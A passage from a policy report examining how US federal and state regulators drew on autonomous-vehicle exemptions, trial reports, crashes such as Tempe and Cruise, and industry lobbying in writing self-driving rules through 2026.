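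NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. It had wanted the program to cover a substantial share of all self-driving operations, but companies' comments persuaded it that few would join. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes several of these comments. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, thought the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. The ACES Mobility Coalition, another industry group, saw no meaningful safety benefit in the program. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors and how the program would fit with state rules.

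The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, drew the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. It wanted the program to be mandatory because it believed unproven technology should not be on unpredictable public roads.

NHTSA is right that a voluntary program produces no data if nobody joins, but the industry's lack of interest was predictable. Most Level 4 operators' vehicles already comply with the standards, so these operators have no use for an exemption. Waymo, which has by far the most driverless miles, had little reason to share data and pay for an assessor to get permission it didn't need.

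NHTSA had also given companies that did need exemptions less reason to join AV STEP. In April 2025 it opened special exemptions to American-built vehicles, and in June it simplified general exemptions. A company could now get what AV STEP offered without agreeing to an independent assessment. When NHTSA withdrew the program, it cited both changes as evidence that it was already meeting AV STEP's goals in other ways.

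That is true as far as removing barriers goes. The Zoox letter also shows that NHTSA can still get detailed data from a company through an individual exemption. With the withdrawal, the public mainly lost access to that data and the independent check on each company's safety claims. The withdrawal also left NHTSA collecting its best information from whichever companies have unusual vehicles. Zoox had to report each robotaxi's mileage because its vehicles have no pedals or wipers, while the federal government requires no such regular report from Waymo, whose cars drive far more.

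The Council's mandatory version would have solved this problem. NHTSA already orders companies to report crashes, so it doesn't need to offer exemptions to get information. However, forcing companies to hire independent assessors might have required a new law.

### Where the 2026 proposals came from

In 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to five standards that would apply to automated vehicles without manual controls. If the agency was learning from exemptions what its standards should require, these changes ought to reflect it.

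| Standard | Proposed change | Published |
|---|---|---|
| No. 102, gear shifting | The vehicle needs no display of the gear position | 16 March |
| Nos. 103 and 104, windshield defrosting, wiping and washing | The standards no longer apply | 16 March |
| No. 110, tires and loading | The tire placard goes on the left, since the vehicle has no "driver's side" | 1 April |
| No. 135, brakes | The vehicle needs no brake pedal but must stop in the same distance | 26 June |

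Regulators did not need a road trial to learn that a vehicle without a driver has no driver's side. The brake proposal is more technical, but it also adapts an existing requirement. The current test measures stopping distance from when a foot presses the pedal. For a vehicle with no pedal, the new test would measure it from when the driving system sends the electronic command. The parking brake would still have to hold the vehicle on a 20% slope for five minutes.

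In its July account of the five changes, NHTSA mentions no crash, mileage or incident data from exempted vehicles. It separately describes a multi-year research project, *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, whose engineers reviewed the standards, identified obstacles and worked out how to reword the requirements and tests. The fourth and last volume came out in December 2025 and covers 23 standards, including the braking tests in No. 135. NHTSA says the purpose was to find "safety-neutral" translations, which keep the existing level of safety while allowing new designs.

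This makes engineering research a much more likely source of the proposals than field experience. NHTSA's short account may leave out some field experience, but engineers can justify changes of this kind at a desk or on a test track.

Exemption applications may still have helped NHTSA decide which standards to change first. Besides the five, it plans to update the standards on controls, lighting, mirrors, stability control, and sun visors and warning labels. The proposed and planned changes cover seven of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption, all except the one on window glass. Starting with the rules that get in the way of a real vehicle would be sensible, but the Volpe Center's 2016 review had already given NHTSA a long list of candidates before Zoox certified anything.

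Trials could have answered some of the remaining questions. In the brake proposal, NHTSA asks whether a phone notification or an alert inside the vehicle might warn passengers of a brake fault better than a conventional warning light. More than half a million people had ridden in Zoox's vehicles by the end of July 2026. NHTSA could have required Zoox, as a condition of the exemption, to test different warnings on some of these riders and report which warnings they noticed.

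The exemptions' weather restrictions also limit what NHTSA can learn. Wipers and defrosters matter most in rain and snow, and the agency has proposed to stop requiring them on vehicles without manual controls. Yet it barred Zoox from driving in heavy rain or snow under the special exemption, and Baker Donelson reports that the commercial exemption restricts bad-weather driving too. The restrictions are a reasonable way to protect passengers, but they have so far mostly kept Zoox's vehicles out of the weather that would test their sensors. A driverless vehicle doesn't need a clear windshield only as long as those sensors stay clean, and they can get dirty or wet too.

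### Data for a performance standard

Exemption data has the best chance of shaping a permanent rule through the planned performance standard for the ADS itself. Questions such as how a robotaxi should behave near smoke, or how reliably it should stay in its lane, are hard to settle by rereading the old standards. Baker Donelson reports that NHTSA expressly intended the reporting conditions in Zoox's exemption to supply data for a national standard. That is a more definite commitment than NHTSA seems to have made about Nuro's reports, but it is still a statement of intent.

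The timetable will make this commitment difficult to keep. Morrison expects the first ADS standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. NHTSA would have to publish a proposal well before then to leave time for comments. Zoox's commercial exemption runs until July 2028, so the company's early reports could inform the proposal, but much of the second year's data might arrive too late.

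NHTSA is also paying for a separate source of evidence. In July 2026 it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE, called ASCEND (spelled "A2SCEND" in its press release). NHTSA says the consortium will bring experts together to gather data and speed up work on performance standards. A full three-year run would end in mid-2029, after the date by which Morrison expects the standards to exist, though interim results could still be useful. NHTSA doesn't say in the announcement whether the experts will see Zoox's monthly reports, which would be an obvious starting point.

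A consortium is well placed to design the objective tests that the law requires. It can specify a dummy cyclist or a cloud of artificial smoke and measure how a vehicle responds. Exemption reports can help it choose what to test, because they describe failures that engineers might not think of, such as one at a fire scene without cones. If the eventual standard included a smoke test and NHTSA cited the June 2026 incident as a reason, the agency would have learned something substantive from an exemption. By the end of July 2026, NHTSA had not announced a proposal for such a test.

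NHTSA may learn less from exemptions as it updates the old standards. The agency expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" after the updates. A Zoox robotaxi that met the revised standards could operate without an exemption, and Zoox would no longer have to send NHTSA the monthly reports that the exemption requires. To keep receiving this data, the agency would have to write the reporting duties into a permanent rule before the exemptions expire, and apply them to Waymo as well.

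## Rules that followed crashes and street incidents

Rules for self-driving vehicles may owe more to accidents than to trial reports. Officials have to say what they will do after a death or a blocked fire engine, but few people ask them to do so when an annual report arrives. The two best-known accidents of the trial years, in Arizona in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, had very different effects.

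### The death in Tempe

Uber expanded its testing in Arizona after a dispute with California's DMV. In December 2016 it started testing in San Francisco without a permit, and the DMV revoked the registrations of its 16 test cars. Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed the company to Arizona, which required neither a testing permit nor regular reports.

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend rules but can't make them, reported in November 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. It labelled her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would walk into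 the car's path.

Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the test driver to prevent crashes. The driver had been looking down at a phone.

The NTSB gave the test driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, and it listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. It then made six recommendations:

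| Addressed to | Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing | Self-assessments are still voluntary |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments, including how companies keep test drivers attentive | NHTSA doesn't approve or comment on them |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers | A 2021 law relies mainly on companies' own certification |
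| Arizona | Have a group of experts review applications before granting permits | The 2021 law requires no such review |
| The association of state motor vehicle agencies | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do the same | The association issued guidance in 2020, which no state has to follow |
| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system | Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020 |

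Inside Global Tech noted in 2026 that manufacturers have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products under the federal scheme. A mandatory assessment that NHTSA had to evaluate would have been much harder to fill with marketing. NHTSA's 2021 reporting order doesn't meet the recommendation either, because companies report under it only after a crash.

The first pedestrian death in a self-driving trial led to very little binding regulation. One likely reason is that officials could treat it as one company's failure. Arizona Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing within eight days, prosecutors later charged the test driver, and Uber never resumed testing in the state. No other company had to change anything, and Arizona still wanted the industry's business.

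The crash that killed Herzberg produced better information than any routine report had. In the 18 months before it, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber. A regulator who received those reports would have seen minor collisions that were mostly other people's fault. The NTSB found the real problems by examining the car's data, its in-cabin video and Uber's design decisions. More frequent crash reports would not have revealed that the software made no allowance for jaywalking.

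California approved its first rules for driverless testing in February 2018, so they were not a response to the Tempe crash in March. They took effect on 2 April, fifteen days after the crash.

A better candidate is the safety case that the California DMV began to require in April 2026. It must cover at least 14 areas, according to Inside Global Tech, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. This is close to what the NTSB had recommended to NHTSA and Arizona more than six years earlier. But the DMV attributes the required contents to guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group that SAE launched in 2019. The group's first published guidance was on how to select, train and supervise test drivers. Tempe may therefore have influenced California's rule through the industry's guidance, but the DMV's explanation of the safety case doesn't confirm this.

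### What Cruise left out

Street incidents in August 2023 led the DMV to ask Cruise on 18 August to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Cruise agreed. The California State Assembly calls the cut voluntary, since the DMV had no power to order one. Cruise presumably knew that if it refused, the DMV might take its whole fleet off the road.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

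Many people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning, when staff met officials and played them a video. According to the DMV, the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging, which the department learned about from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to show the full video but had internet problems, and that they did not mention the dragging to officials at the meeting.

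On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The Assembly's briefing uses both "revoked" and "suspended" for the deployment permit. "Suspended" is correct, and it meant that Cruise could apply to have the permits back once it had fixed the problems. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver aboard, but it never regained the driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

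Other authorities penalized Cruise for what it had left out:

- The CPUC suspended its passenger permits in October 2023 and approved a settlement of $112,500 the following June.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, because Cruise's crash reports under the federal order had omitted the dragging.
- Federal prosecutors reached an agreement with Cruise in November 2024, in which the company admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

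This case exposed a weakness in every reporting scheme described so far, which is that they all rely on companies to describe their own failures. Cruise's reports on its worst crash left out the most serious part, and the DMV found out because another agency had better information. Regulators who analyse hundreds of company reports should therefore check a sample against the original video and vehicle data.

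The 2026 rules make such checks easier. After an incident, the DMV can now send a company a "preliminary information notice" and require an answer within 72 hours, or 24 hours in cases such as a death or serious injury. It can ask for video, the software version and a full account of the causes. A company can lose its deployment permit for misleading the department in any submission, including a routine data report. The DMV doesn't name Cruise as the reason for these changes, but they would have helped in October 2023, when the department waited ten days for the whole video.

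### Assembly Bill 1777

San Francisco had complained about stopped driverless cars well before the October crash. In January 2023 its transportation authority sent the CPUC a record of 911 calls about the cars blocking traffic, in some cases apparently for hours. The incidents clustered on downtown streets, transit routes and the 12% of streets that account for more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes. Although people are more likely to report stopped cars in these places, the cars also do the most harm there.

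The legislature responded to the city's public safety officials with Assembly Bill 1777, according to the Assembly's briefing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 27 September 2024, and its main duties began on 1 July 2026:

- **Emergency contact.** Companies must run a telephone line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds. Cars must also have a two-way voice link, so that a firefighter standing beside one can talk to the company.
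- **Moving the car.** Remote staff must be able to immobilize a car, and either move it as an emergency official directs or let the official move it.
- **Geofencing.** Officials can declare an area off limits during an emergency. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave the area or avoid it.
- **Notices of noncompliance.** Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law.

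The notices matter for learning because they give the DMV an officer's account of events, not just the company's. But the company delivers them, and has 72 hours after receiving a notice to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it urgent. According to the Assembly's briefing, police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and it is unclear how they could check whether the notice arrived. The DMV could fix this by having officers file a copy directly.

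A notice also carries no set penalty. A human driver who runs a red light pays a fine and may eventually lose their license, but according to the briefing, it is unclear what the DMV will do when a company receives a notice. If the department counts notices by type and location, it could learn which traffic laws the cars break most often.

### Powers short of a shutdown

The DMV's power to restrict a permit comes from its own April 2026 rules, which go beyond AB 1777. The department can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area, road types, speed or hours, or keep its cars off the road in certain weather. It can also require a test driver or support staff in the car. It can do any of this immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. To have a restriction lifted, the company must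 submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

These powers make enforcement more credible. A regulator whose only penalty is a shutdown will hesitate to use it for a moderate problem, and companies know that. By the Assembly's count, the DMV had acted against only two permit holders by June 2026, Pony.ai and Cruise. The new rules allow measures like the department's November 2026 ban on Waymo using freeways. Under the old rules, the department would have had to suspend Waymo's permit, tolerate the hazard, or negotiate, as it had with Cruise.

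The DMV could also learn from restrictions. If it halved a company's fleet in one district but not in another, it could see whether the cars blocked fire engines less often per mile or only less often overall. The department could ask for this comparison because the company must submit data before a restriction ends. But the rules don't set a standard that the data must meet, and Inside Global Tech notes that they don't define "unreasonable risk", one of the main grounds for suspending or revoking a permit.

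### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's fleet made the 1,593 long stops described earlier. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo later updated its software to handle dark signals better.

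The DMV's new rules on emergency calls and fleet restrictions came out four months after the blackout but were not a response to it. The 30-second deadline was already in AB 1777, and the DMV had proposed the power to restrict fleets in April 2025. In its last revision, a month after the blackout, the department made no further change to the section on restricting testing permits, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026).

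A regulator learning from the blackout would have examined response times closely. A 53-minute wait is 106 times the new 30-second limit. In its comments on the revised rules, SFMTA said it was disappointed that the DMV relied on companies to certify that they would meet the limit. SFMTA had suggested that companies regularly report how often they meet it, but the final rules don't require this.

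The California DMV had also dropped a related requirement from its 2025 draft. Companies applying to test driverless cars would have had to state the response times, locations and number of staff responsible for retrieving stuck cars. The DMV explains that it removed these details because commenters said they vary with operational needs. They do vary, but cities need to know how, because a company with enough staff for a normal day may have far too few when hundreds of cars stop at once.

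The new reports may not record another blackout well either. An immobilization counts only if someone has to retrieve or drive the car, and according to the Assembly's briefing, the Waymo cars finished their trips and returned to their depot. If most of them did so without a human driving, most of the 1,593 stops would not have counted. Geofencing would have helped keep more cars out of the affected area, but a car stuck at a dark signal can't leave when ordered to.

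### Where ten of the 2026 provisions came from

The DMV had to publish its reasons for each part of the April 2026 rules, so readers can check what the agency says prompted them. The table covers ten of the more important provisions.

| Provision | Documented trigger | Type | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of immobilized cars | Reports of stopped cars in 2021 and 2022, and a federal investigation of Cruise | Incident | Firm: the DMV says so |
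| Limits on fleet, area, hours or weather | The DMV could previously only shut a company down | Incident | Likely: the Assembly's briefing compares them to the Cruise fleet cut, but the DMV names no incident |
| Urgent demands for information | The DMV's need for quick information on severe incidents | Incident | Plausible: the rule fits the Cruise case, but the DMV doesn't mention it |
| Police notices of noncompliance | AB 1777 | Statute | Firm |
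| 30-second response and geofencing | AB 1777 | Statute | Firm |
| Minimum of 50,000 test miles for cars | Testing data from companies that had already won driverless permits | Trial data | Firm on the source, weak on why that distance is enough |
| System-failure reports in place of disengagement reports | Companies' comments on the draft | Industry request | Firm |
| Hard-braking reports | Research on human drivers and insurers' practice | Outside research | Firm |
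| Safety case | Guidance from the industry's safety consortium | Industry guidance | Firm on the contents, less so on why the DMV required one |
| More detailed plans for first responders | The DMV's roundtables with first responders, and the consortium's guidance | Local evidence and industry guidance | Firm, but the DMV doesn't say how much each contributed |

Three of the ten provisions probably came from incidents, although the DMV confirms only one of them. Two more came from a statute passed in response to San Francisco's complaints about incidents. Five provisions are therefore linked to street incidents, compared with one that came from companies' testing data. Industry comments prompted one, industry guidance shaped one and part of another, and outside research led to the last.

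The count depends on which provisions go into the table. Listing geofencing separately from the 30-second response would add another provision that came from a statute. Including the new permission for small self-driving shuttles would add one requested by transit agencies, accessibility advocates and shuttle makers. But no reasonable selection would make routine reports the main source. Of the ten provisions, the DMV bases only the mileage minimum on data companies had submitted. That data came from permit applications, so the annual reports may have contributed little even to this provision.

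The DMV's stated reasons may also differ from its real ones. A statement of reasons has to survive a legal challenge, and citing a statute or a published study is safer than citing an embarrassing episode with one company. Incidents probably influenced more of the rules than the department admits. For example, the DMV cited research to justify the hard-braking reports, but NHTSA had also investigated Cruise over hard braking and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

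Regulators may also have learned more from trials than their documents show. The DMV repeatedly justifies its standards for remote staff by citing its "experience regulating autonomous vehicles", without naming a report or an event. Its officials may well have learned a lot from years of meetings and applications, but without a record, nobody outside the department can check or use what they learned.

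Some of the provisions had more than one possible source. Before the DMV formally proposed requiring immobilization reports, the California Legislature was considering AB 3061, which would have required similar reports. Lawmakers changed the bill's term "unplanned stop" to "vehicle immobilization". The bill's findings mention driverless cars that shut down and blocked intersections. The bill did not become law, but it shows that lawmakers and the DMV were reacting to the same events.

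These incidents were also results of the trials, since the state had let companies test and deploy the driverless cars that blocked San Francisco's streets. Officials discovered a problem that few had planned for. In this sense, California did learn from its trials, though mostly through emergency calls, news reports and angry city officials.

Regulators who rely on incidents learn little about how common a problem is, as San Francisco found when it counted stalled cars. They also learn about the problem late, after someone has been delayed or hurt.

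### Arizona and Texas

Arizona and Texas are a rough comparison for California, because both allowed driverless cars on their roads without anything like its reporting program. If they ended up with rules similar to California's, the reports probably weren't necessary to produce those rules.

Arizona's framework dates from an executive order that Ducey signed on 1 March 2018, seventeen days before Herzberg died. It required companies that wanted to run cars without a driver to certify that the cars could obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the system failed. The order also told the state to write a protocol for how police should deal with such cars. In 2021 the legislature passed House Bill 2813, which largely wrote these rules into law and required companies to give the authorities a plan for dealing with police. The law's main features existed before the Tempe crash,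 so the crash probably didn't prompt them. They can't have come from state trial reports either, since Arizona didn't collect any.

Texas at first required even less. A 2017 law, Senate Bill 2205, allowed driverless cars that were insured, carried a recording device and could obey traffic law. It required no permit or regular reports, and it barred cities from making their own rules. Austin could still record problems, and after Cruise cars jammed streets near the University of Texas in September 2023, it collected and published complaints from residents and city departments.

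In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 2807, which requires companies to get state authorization before they run driverless vehicles commercially. They must certify that the vehicles meet a list of conditions and give the state a plan for first responders. The state can suspend or restrict an authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. Austin's complaints and Cruise's collapse in California may have helped persuade lawmakers to pass this law. But most of the conditions repeat the 2017 law or resemble Arizona's certification system, so lawmakers could have written them without local evidence.

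Texas adopted two of the provisions in the California table, plans for first responders and powers to restrict a company, without a state reporting program. This supports the view that California didn't need its annual reports to write those provisions. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Texas lawmakers could read about what happened in San Francisco, borrow from California's rules, and consult the federal crash reports.

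California's requirements for test mileage, immobilization reports and hard-braking data have no close equivalent in Arizona or Texas law. These rules mostly concern collecting information, and a state that already collects some is more likely to notice what is missing. Arizona and Texas have instead depended on outsiders to find problems. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses about 20 times. The school district complained, NHTSA investigated, and Waymo recalled its software that December. The evidence was good because the buses already had cameras to catch human drivers, but no one had installed similar cameras to watch for the cars' other mistakes.

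## Industry influence on what was reported and required

Companies had plenty of chances to shape California's rules. The California DMV received 80 written comments on its 2026 regulations, and 30 people spoke at its hearing in June 2025. According to the department's list, 20 of the speakers came from companies that make automated vehicles or their software, three from the companies' trade association and five from business groups. The other two represented a county transportation authority and San Francisco's taxi workers. San Francisco, Los Angeles and the Teamsters sent written comments.

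Attendance was lopsided, but that doesn't prove regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss's test requires a stated public interest, a repeated shift away from it, and industry action that plausibly caused the shift. For the DMV, the public interest is easy to state because state law requires the department to set the standards it considers necessary for safe operation on public roads.

The April 2026 rules are stricter than the old rules but looser than the DMV's own April 2025 draft in at least a dozen places, so whether policy shifted away from the public interest depends on the baseline. The old rules were weak, so improving on them proves little, and an agency may put more into a draft than it expects to keep. A more useful test is what information or protection the public lost with each change, and whether the DMV had a good reason for making it.

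### Who got what in the 2026 rules

The table lists some of the requests the DMV answered in its statement of reasons. The department often credits a change to "stakeholders" without naming them. If its reason for the change was the cost to manufacturers, the table lists the request as the industry's.

| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Keep two-year testing permits instead of moving to annual ones | Granted |
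| Industry | Drop the list of every route and local road that heavy trucks will use | Granted |
| Industry | Describe the evidence for a safety case instead of submitting all of it | Granted |
| Industry | Drop individual permits for remote assistants, who advise a car but don't drive it | Granted |
| Waymo | Drop individual permits for remote drivers too | Refused |
| Waymo | Report quarterly instead of monthly | Granted for deployment, refused for testing |
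| Waymo | Stop treating an open safety recall as grounds for suspension | Refused |
| Alliance for Automotive Innovation | Accept each company's own statement of its vehicle's automation level | Refused |
| San Francisco County Transportation Authority | Collect mileage from deployed vehicles | Granted, quarterly |
| San Francisco County Transportation Authority | Require a million test miles before each new phase | Refused |
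| Teamsters | Require independent audits of safety cases | Refused |
| Los Angeles Department of Transportation | Give cities unredacted data | Refused |

Some of the changes the industry won did the public little or no harm. The draft rules would have made companies update their instructions for first responders every quarter. The final rules require a yearly review, with updates when something changes, and a firefighter dealing with several companies is probably better off with fewer versions. The draft would also have required cars to identify every type of emergency vehicle. Companies must now certify that their cars detect active emergency vehicles and respond as traffic law requires, which matters more on the road than identifying each type.

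The permit term is harder to judge. Annual renewal would have given the DMV a fixed date each year to review every company. The department argues that its new reports and its power to ask questions make this unnecessary. The two-year term for driverless testing restarts whenever the DMV approves a major change, so a company that keeps expanding might rarely reach an ordinary renewal, though it would still have to submit a safety case and test data for each expansion.

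The change to the safety case is more worrying, because companies no longer have to submit their full evidence. The California DMV says this evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous", so companies need only describe it and explain how it supports their argument. That may suit a small staff, but the department will usually read a company's account of its tests without seeing the tests themselves. Such accounts can leave out important facts, as Cruise's account of its October 2023 crash did.

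The DMV also dropped a requirement that companies send a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, after commenters said it was unclear what counted as "material". The department could have defined the word instead, for example as a new type of sensor or a change in how the car responds to pedestrians. Without the requirement, the department may have an outdated safety case until the company next submits an application or the department asks for a new one.

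When the DMV dropped the truck routes, the safety case updates and the details of how companies retrieve stuck cars, it offered the same reassurance each time, that it could send a company a "request for information". But in the same rulemaking, also after industry comments, it weakened that power by removing the default ten-day deadline for replies and shortening the list of events that can prompt a request. Companies had argued that a request should follow a substantiated incident, such as a traffic violation or an unreasonable risk of injury.

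The DMV also dropped a default 72-hour deadline for answering the more urgent preliminary information notices. Companies must now make a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time. The DMV can still demand an answer within 72 hours or less, but it has to decide to do so each time.

Under these changes, the DMV must know to ask for information it would otherwise have received routinely. California already learned about stopped cars mainly after they had blocked someone's way, and the changes make such late discovery more likely.

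The DMV held firm on some important points. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted it to rely on manufacturers to state a vehicle's level of automation, which would have let a company avoid the whole program by calling its system Level 2. The department kept the right to check those claims against marketing, owner's manuals, media reports and whistleblowers' evidence. It also kept its restrictions on heavy trucks on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, though it loosened the exceptions.

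Cities won one change that is very important for later research. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority pointed out that the draft did not seem to require mileage reports from deployed vehicles, which do most of the driving, and the DMV added the requirement. Without it, the state would have had crash and immobilization counts for commercial fleets but no mileage from which to calculate rates, as is the case with the federal crash reports.

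The authority had less success with its proposals for numerical standards. It wanted limits on collisions, injuries and immobilized cars, and a definition of "unreasonable risk", but the DMV preferred to judge each case separately. The DMV also refused to raise the minimum test mileage to a million, saying that this could impose a disproportionate burden on low-speed and limited services without making them correspondingly safer. By the same calculation as before, a million miles without an injury would rule out an injury rate more than about four times the national average, while the 50,000 miles the DMV chose would rule out only a rate more than 77 times the average. A million miles would be a much stronger test, though it still couldn't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

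San Francisco noted that the California DMV's August 2024 draft rules would have required remote drivers and assistants to hold California licenses and work in the state. The department had dropped the requirement by April 2025, before the formal comment period began. When the Teamsters and San Francisco asked for it back, the department explained that companies may run remote operations from elsewhere under its other controls. Its statement of reasons covers only changes made after April 2025, so readers can't learn from it who persuaded the department to drop the requirement. Lobbying may well be most effective at that early stage.

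### Trade secrets

Companies can also influence what outsiders learn from a trial by keeping its records secret. In January 2022 Waymo sued the DMV to stop it from releasing parts of the company's permit file. Someone had requested the file under California's public records law. The disputed parts covered topics such as how Waymo's cars handle emergencies and what the company does after a collision. Waymo argued that these were trade secrets that competitors could exploit. A Sacramento judge granted a preliminary injunction the following month.

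The injunction did not weaken the DMV's own review, because the DMV could still read the whole file, but it prevented outside engineers from checking that review. Waymo's cars stalled across San Francisco in the blackout of December 2025. To find out whether the company had told the DMV how it would handle a large power cut, outsiders would need documents of the kind Waymo had sued to protect.

The dispute at the CPUC concerned data that companies must file every quarter. By November 2024, no company had claimed confidentiality for its pilot reports, which were all on the commission's website but contained the least information. The deployment reports were much more detailed, and the CPUC records that Cruise and Waymo had claimed confidentiality for some of the information in them on trips, incidents and complaints, and vehicle charging.

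Suppose a company discloses 40 complaints in a quarter, 30 of them from downtown, but withholds from the public where its trips took place. Its cars may handle downtown streets badly, or three-quarters of its trips may have been downtown. A researcher can't tell which without the trip data, and the CPUC's staff, who have the data, can tell only if they have time to analyze it.

San Francisco asked the commission to decide in advance which data fields companies could keep secret. It wanted license plates and the exact locations of incidents to be public. The city's taxi workers added that a driverless car has no driver whose privacy needs protecting. Cruise and Zoox replied that the commission's ordinary confidentiality procedure was enough. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox also opposed the extra requirements the commission had imposed on ride-hailing companies' confidentiality claims.

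The CPUC kept the ordinary procedure and put off the decision until it had a complete claim, reasoning that companies had not yet had a chance to comment on the categories of data created by its new rules. This was procedurally fair, but it made the public wait even for data in categories that had been in dispute before the new rules.

Some secrecy is justified. Companies that have spent heavily on their software need to keep its design from rivals, and commenters warned the DMV that published instructions for overriding a car could help people misuse it. But companies rarely need to hide where their cars blocked buses, since passengers could see that for themselves. Regulators could protect software designs while publishing the time, place and length of every stoppage.

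In its comments to the California DMV, Los Angeles asked for cities to receive unredacted crash reports, along with vehicle locations and mileage broken down by county and large city. The DMV replied that its rules don't require it to release unredacted data, and that local mileage figures would burden manufacturers and might be inconsistent or incomplete. The objection to local mileage figures is hard to accept, because companies already have to report an immobilized car's coordinates and can surely work out which county it was in.

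### Emails and careers

In March 2018, ten days after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the Guardian reported on emails between Uber and Arizona Governor Doug Ducey's office. Uber had offered the governor's staff workspace in San Francisco, and Ducey had promoted the company on Twitter at its request. The emails also showed that Uber had been testing in Phoenix since August 2016 without a public announcement. Ducey did not publicly welcome the company until that December. His office denied that the testing was secret.

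The emails show that Uber had easy access to Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, and got favours from him, but they are weaker evidence that Uber changed the rules. Arizona had no stricter testing rule to abandon, and an executive order of August 2015 had already directed state agencies to support self-driving tests. Waymo tested under the same light rules. Ducey wanted the industry's jobs and investment, so he might have chosen a similar policy without Uber's attention. To show regulatory capture, the emails would need to include something like a draft reporting requirement that his staff dropped because Uber objected.

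Officials also move between NHTSA and the companies it regulates. David Strickland ran the agency until 2014 and later spoke for a coalition that Ford, Google, Lyft, Uber and Volvo founded to promote self-driving cars. Mark Rosekind left as administrator in January 2017 and joined Zoox that year. Nat Beuse, who led NHTSA's vehicle safety research, went to Uber's self-driving unit and then to Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. He spoke for Aurora at the DMV's 2025 hearing. Jonathan Morrison went from chief counsel at NHTSA to a legal job at Apple, which was then testing self-driving cars, and later returned to NHTSA as administrator.

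The most awkward case is James Owens, who was NHTSA's acting administrator when the agency gave Nuro its exemption in February 2020 and is now Nuro's chief legal and policy officer. This doesn't show that the prospect of a job affected the decision. Nuro made little use of the exemption, which came with reporting duties. A critic would need evidence that Owens and Nuro discussed a job before the decision, or that Owens overruled staff who opposed the exemption.

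The pattern might still matter if officials go easy on companies that could hire them. NHTSA's treatment of Zoox is some evidence against this. Zoox had hired a former head of NHTSA, but the agency still opened an investigation into the company's vehicle in 2023 and kept it open for more than two years.

Former regulators can also argue for better regulation. In the personal essay *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Owens (2025) calls for NHTSA to develop traffic scenarios that an automated vehicle should be able to handle, as a basis for future performance requirements. Owens also proposes a program in which developers submit data on unusual situations so that all developers can learn from them. This would help spread lessons that now tend to stay within one company. These proposals also serve the industry. Owens argues that companies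 need to know the future requirements before they invest in large fleets, and hopes that sharing data will reduce the test miles they have to drive.

### Laws that keep cities out

Several states have barred cities from regulating self-driving vehicles. In 2015, Tennessee stopped local governments from banning them. Texas and North Carolina passed broader restrictions on local governments in 2017, and Florida followed in 2019. California's cities cannot issue or refuse robotaxi permits, and SB 915, a 2024 bill that would have let them regulate the services, failed.

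The argument for statewide rules is strong. A robotaxi can cross several city boundaries in one trip, and it would be unreasonable to require different software or equipment in each city. A small city is also unlikely to have engineers who can judge a safety case. Uniform rules benefit companies, but they also benefit passengers who travel between cities.

The same laws can also weaken the source of information that worked best, the records that cities such as San Francisco and Austin kept of problems on their own streets. A city with no say over permits has less leverage when it asks a company for data. States could avoid this by giving cities a right to data from their own streets while keeping control of the rules. California has kept control of the rules but has not given cities that right.

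Companies usually prefer one regulator to dozens, so they probably lobbied for at least some of the state laws that bar local regulation of autonomous vehicles. But that preference doesn't show that lobbying got the laws passed, since legislators had other reasons to vote for them, including a general dislike of local regulation in some states. Proving capture would take a bill's drafting history, or amendments that can be traced to a company.

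### The companies' defence

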